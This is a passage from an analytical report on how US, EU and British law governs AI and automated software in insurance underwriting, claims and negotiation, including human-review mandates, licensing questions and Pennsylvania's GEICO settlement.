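Under the model law, a regulator can act if an insurer knowingly disregards the rules or breaks them often enough to indicate a general business practice. Automation makes the second condition easier to prove. Suppose a few of an insurer's 40 adjusters deduct wear twice when they value cars. An examiner would have to read hundreds of files to find a pattern. If a program deducts wear twice for every car, the examiner can find the fault with one test case and use the log to count the owners affected.

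The model law's weakness is that it does not give claimants a right to sue, although some states allow such suits on other grounds. A driver offered $9,500 for an injury worth $14,000 can complain to the regulator, but must first suspect that the offer is too low.

### Laws that reserve denials for people

Some states require a human decision, mainly in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such denials since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually. Arizona's wording is aimed at the kind of bulk denials alleged against Cigna.

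A Florida bill would have extended this principle to other kinds of insurance. It would have stopped insurers, including workers' compensation carriers, from denying or reducing a claim solely because of an AI system's output, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. The first committee to consider it approved it by 18 votes to none. AIF, a business group that opposed the bill, adds in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that a professional would have had to review the claim independently, and that denial letters would have had to state that AI was not the only factor. The bill passed the House but died in a Senate committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

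The bill would have left a lot of room for automation. An insurer's software could still have paid claims in full with no human involvement. The bill's effect on settlement offers is less clear. If a claimant demands $60,000 for a neck injury and the software offers $15,000, that could be a partial denial or the first counteroffer in a negotiation. Under the second reading, the software could have negotiated a settlement without a person.

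The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) defined a "qualified human professional" as someone with legal authority to adjust or deny claims who could exercise that authority on the claim in question. The definition did not require the person to have enough time or information to review the claim. An adjuster who approved a denial every two minutes would have qualified, and only the separate requirement of an independent review could have exposed the problem.

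### Whether software needs a licence to negotiate

Every American state requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* sets out Arizona's definitions. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating means "conferring directly with or offering advice directly to a purchaser" about the substantive benefits, terms or conditions of a particular contract, but only if the person doing so also sells insurance or obtains it for purchasers.

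The legal meaning is therefore narrower than the everyday one. If the food manufacturer were in Arizona, its broker's software agent would legally be "negotiating" when it advised the manufacturer to accept a larger deductible for a lower premium, but not when it bargained with an underwriter's agent, because neither agent is the purchaser.

A "person" under these laws is an individual or a business, so software cannot hold a licence, and the practical question is whether the firm behind it has one. A licensed broker can argue that its software is a tool, much like a quoting website. But states also license the individuals who advise customers, usually after an exam, and it is unclear whether a licensed employee must supervise each of the software's conversations. Insurers generally do not need this type of licence to sell their own policies, so the question is simpler for them.

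General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell told one that they drove a 2021 BMW in Austin and asked what cover to buy. It suggested several insurers and a comparison tool, much as a magazine article might. When they then told it to act as their personal insurance agent, it recommended a named policy, estimated the premium at $75 to $110 a month and offered to help with the quote form. As far as the lawyers knew, the company that owned the chatbot had no insurance licence.

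Under Arizona's wording, the second answer looks more like soliciting than negotiating, because the chatbot did not obtain the policy for the customer. If the chatbot also collected quotes and bought a policy, it would be harder to argue that the company did not need a licence. Husch Blackwell reports that regulators have given no clear guidance.

Licensed insurers have avoided part of the problem by using the chatbot only as a sales channel. *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that Liberty Mutual sells car and home insurance inside ChatGPT but generates the quotes with its own rating engine. This keeps the language model from inventing a price. Regulators have not settled whether a human agent should then look after the customer or receive a commission.

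Claims handling has its own licensing rules, and one of them covers software that makes the final decision. For insurance on phones and other portable electronics, Florida allows unlicensed staff to enter claims into a program that calculates and resolves them, if a licensed adjuster supervises the staff. This rule could be a model for other small claims, but it would suit injury claims poorly because the most important information may not be on the form.

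### Pennsylvania's agreement with GEICO

Enforcement of the newer AI guidance has been rare. As of spring 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. A year later, Pennsylvania's attorney general reached an agreement with the car insurer GEICO.

The case described in Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion* (2026) began with a complaint from a woman in West Philadelphia who had recently bought a GEICO policy. GEICO reviews new customers during their first 60 days, and a tool with AI features selected her for further checks. GEICO asked her for documents and warned that it would cancel the policy if she didn't send them. She believed she had sent what it wanted, but the attorney general alleged that GEICO's final message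 didn't make clear that the documents were inadequate. GEICO cancelled the policy, and she kept driving without knowing she was uninsured.

GEICO agreed to give customers selected for review another week to send documents. It will accept one proof of residency instead of two, and a driving licence is enough if the address matches the policy. It will train its customer service staff on the new requirements. It also promised to act consistently with the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's AI guidance, which is based on the NAIC bulletin. The announcement mentions no fine, and the settlement is not an admission that GEICO broke the law.

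Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the case as a sign of closer scrutiny and advises insurers to keep AI decisions under human oversight. Its headline refers to claims handling, but the tool was part of an underwriting review. The settlement terms do not require a person to approve a cancellation, and the announcement does not state whether a person approved this one or why the tool selected this customer.

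Most of the remedies would make just as much sense if GEICO had chosen customers for review at random. A clear letter and an extra week would probably have prevented the harm. The case also shows a limit of exception review. The tool flagged an unusual file for a closer look, as such tools are meant to do, and that review led to the cancellation.

GEICO's promise about AI guidance may still matter because it is a specific commitment to the attorney general, who could use it against the company if a similar complaint arose. The guidance was already in force in Pennsylvania, but it only interprets other laws. Insurance Journal reported that the investigation grew out of a single complaint, so review on appeal worked in this case, but only after the customer had lost her cover.

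### European Union rules

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation contains a broader right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Most customers therefore get human review only if they ask for it after the decision.

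The rules are stricter for health data, and they affect almost every injury claim. A firm generally needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, before it makes a fully automated decision using medical records.

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a program's valuation of an injury could count as an automated decision even if an adjuster sends the offer.

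An offer is less certain to count as a decision, because the claimant can turn it down. An outright refusal to pay is more likely to count as one, and a final offer to someone who cannot afford to wait for a trial might be too.

The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for negotiated insurance. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems for car, home or commercial insurance, or for claims of any kind. Firms that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must design the systems so that those people can understand and override them, and must help them stay aware of automation bias.

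These duties on high-risk insurance systems do not start until 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July moved the date from August 2026, which was still the timetable when Araullo cited it in the April article on CFC's pilot. CFC's commercial cyber policies would not fall into the high-risk insurance category on either date.

A separate duty in the Act does apply to ordinary claims. Since August 2026, a system that interacts directly with people must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. An injured person should therefore know when they are negotiating with a program, but the Act gives them no right to ask for a human adjuster instead.

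In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the EU AI Act. Under the opinion, insurers should assess the risk of each system and set controls in proportion to it, including human oversight, record-keeping and explanations that suit the audience. The opinion covers commercial underwriting and claims as well as consumer policies. But it creates no new obligations, and a customer cannot use it to demand a review.

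### British rules

Britain has no AI statute for insurance and relies mainly on holding people inside firms responsible. Under the senior managers regime, insurers and brokers must make named managers accountable for parts of the business. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

No British regulator appears to have used this power over an insurer's AI system. The nearest precedent is from banking, where the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. Abarca had not done enough to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. A manager at an insurer who accepts a vendor's word that its negotiating software is safe could face a similar case.

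Conduct rules also require insurers to handle customers' claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who in insurance include many small businesses. Individuals and small businesses can take a dispute with their own insurer to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. This gives them an appeal to a human reviewer outside the firm, which few other countries' rules in this area provide.

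Britain loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, firms have been able to make most significant decisions about people automatically without first showing that a contract, a law or consent justifies it. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having someone click to approve a decision without considering it should not be enough to avoid these safeguards.

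The old restrictions largely remain for health data. An insurer needs explicit consent, or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest, to let software alone decide a claim using medical records. A car insurer pricing a policy from mileage and postcode has much more freedom.

### The same software in two negotiations

These rules treat the food manufacturer and the driver with the neck injury very differently. In the manufacturer's example, a broker's software agent and an underwriter's agent agree on a £370,000 premium for the factories, and no person reads the exchange. In the driver's example, the driver claims against the other motorist's insurer, whose program reads the driver's medical records, values the injury and negotiates a settlement.

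| Rule | Factory placement | Injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Governance duties for a licensed insurer, but often not for the specialists who take such risks | Governance duties for the insurer |
| American claims practices law | Irrelevant until there is a claim | Reasonable investigation and fair settlement, enforced mainly by regulators |
| EU data protection law | No right, because the manufacturer is a company | Human intervention and limits on using health data, if the outcome counts as a decision |
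| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| British automated-decision law | No right, because the manufacturer is a company | Human intervention and limits on using health data, if the outcome counts as a decision |
| British senior managers regime | A named manager is accountable at each firm | A named manager is accountable at the insurer |
| British Consumer Duty | Excluded as a large commercial risk | Does not protect the driver, who is not this insurer's customer |

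No rule in the table gives the manufacturer a right to have a person review its contract. It relies instead on the firms' own governance and on contract law, under which the deal is probably binding. Lloyd's asks syndicates that use Digital Follow to keep manual controls, but those mainly protect the syndicates. The manufacturer could sue its broker for negligence, but only after something had gone wrong.

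The driver has more protection, although less of it comes from insurance regulation than one might expect. In Europe, the best argument for having a person make the decision rests on data protection law. In most American states, no rule requires a person to decide a motor injury claim. In Britain, the conduct rules and the ombudsman would help a driver who claimed for the car from their own insurer, but they do little for someone claiming against someone else's policy.

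A different kind of requirement applies in England and Wales, where an insurer may not settle a whiplash claim from a car accident until it has seen suitable medical evidence. Parliament introduced the ban to discourage exaggerated claims, but it also means that a medical expert must examine the claimant before software can close the case. An insurer could not meet this requirement by telling an adjuster to approve settlements faster.

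### Whether companies need less protection

There is a reasonable case for treating the manufacturer and the driver differently. The manufacturer has a broker, can afford a lawyer and buys insurance every year. It can ask ten insurers for quotes and write a cancellation period or a human approval into its contracts. The driver may have one injury claim in a lifetime, against an insurer they did not choose. Mandatory review would also cost money. If it delayed each commercial policy by two days, many buyers might prefer to accept the risk of going without review and get their cover sooner.

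However, this argument holds only if the manufacturer's expertise is used. The case for lighter rules is that a large company can look after itself because an experienced broker reads the wording and notices when a question about sprinklers has a strange answer. If the broker's agent handles the exchange and nobody reads it, the company still legally has a broker but has lost some of the protection that justified those rules. An expert underwriter does not make up for this, because the underwriter works for the insurer.

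Some companies have no expertise in insurance. A bakery that pays £1,000 for liability cover will not spend £600 on two hours of a lawyer's time to check it. In Europe, a baker who trades in their own name may be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision is about an individual. If the same baker sets up a limited company and insures that instead, the company has no such right. Britain protects small firms somewhat better, because its conduct rules and ombudsman also cover them.

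People other than the policyholder also depend on commercial policies. If two automated agents agree on an exclusion that nobody notices, a bakery's injured customer may find that the business has no cover and too little money to pay damages. The customer was not a party to the contract and could not have asked for a human review. Compulsory insurance laws address this for cars and, in many places, for employees' injuries, but most commercial cover is voluntary.

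Regulators could require brokers to tell clients when software negotiates for them, keep the messages, and name an employee who will explain the terms on request. This would cost much less than requiring a person to approve every commercial quote, and it would give clients a reason to ask questions before a loss. A company as large as the food manufacturer can already demand these commitments from its broker, but the bakery has little bargaining power and may not know that software is involved.
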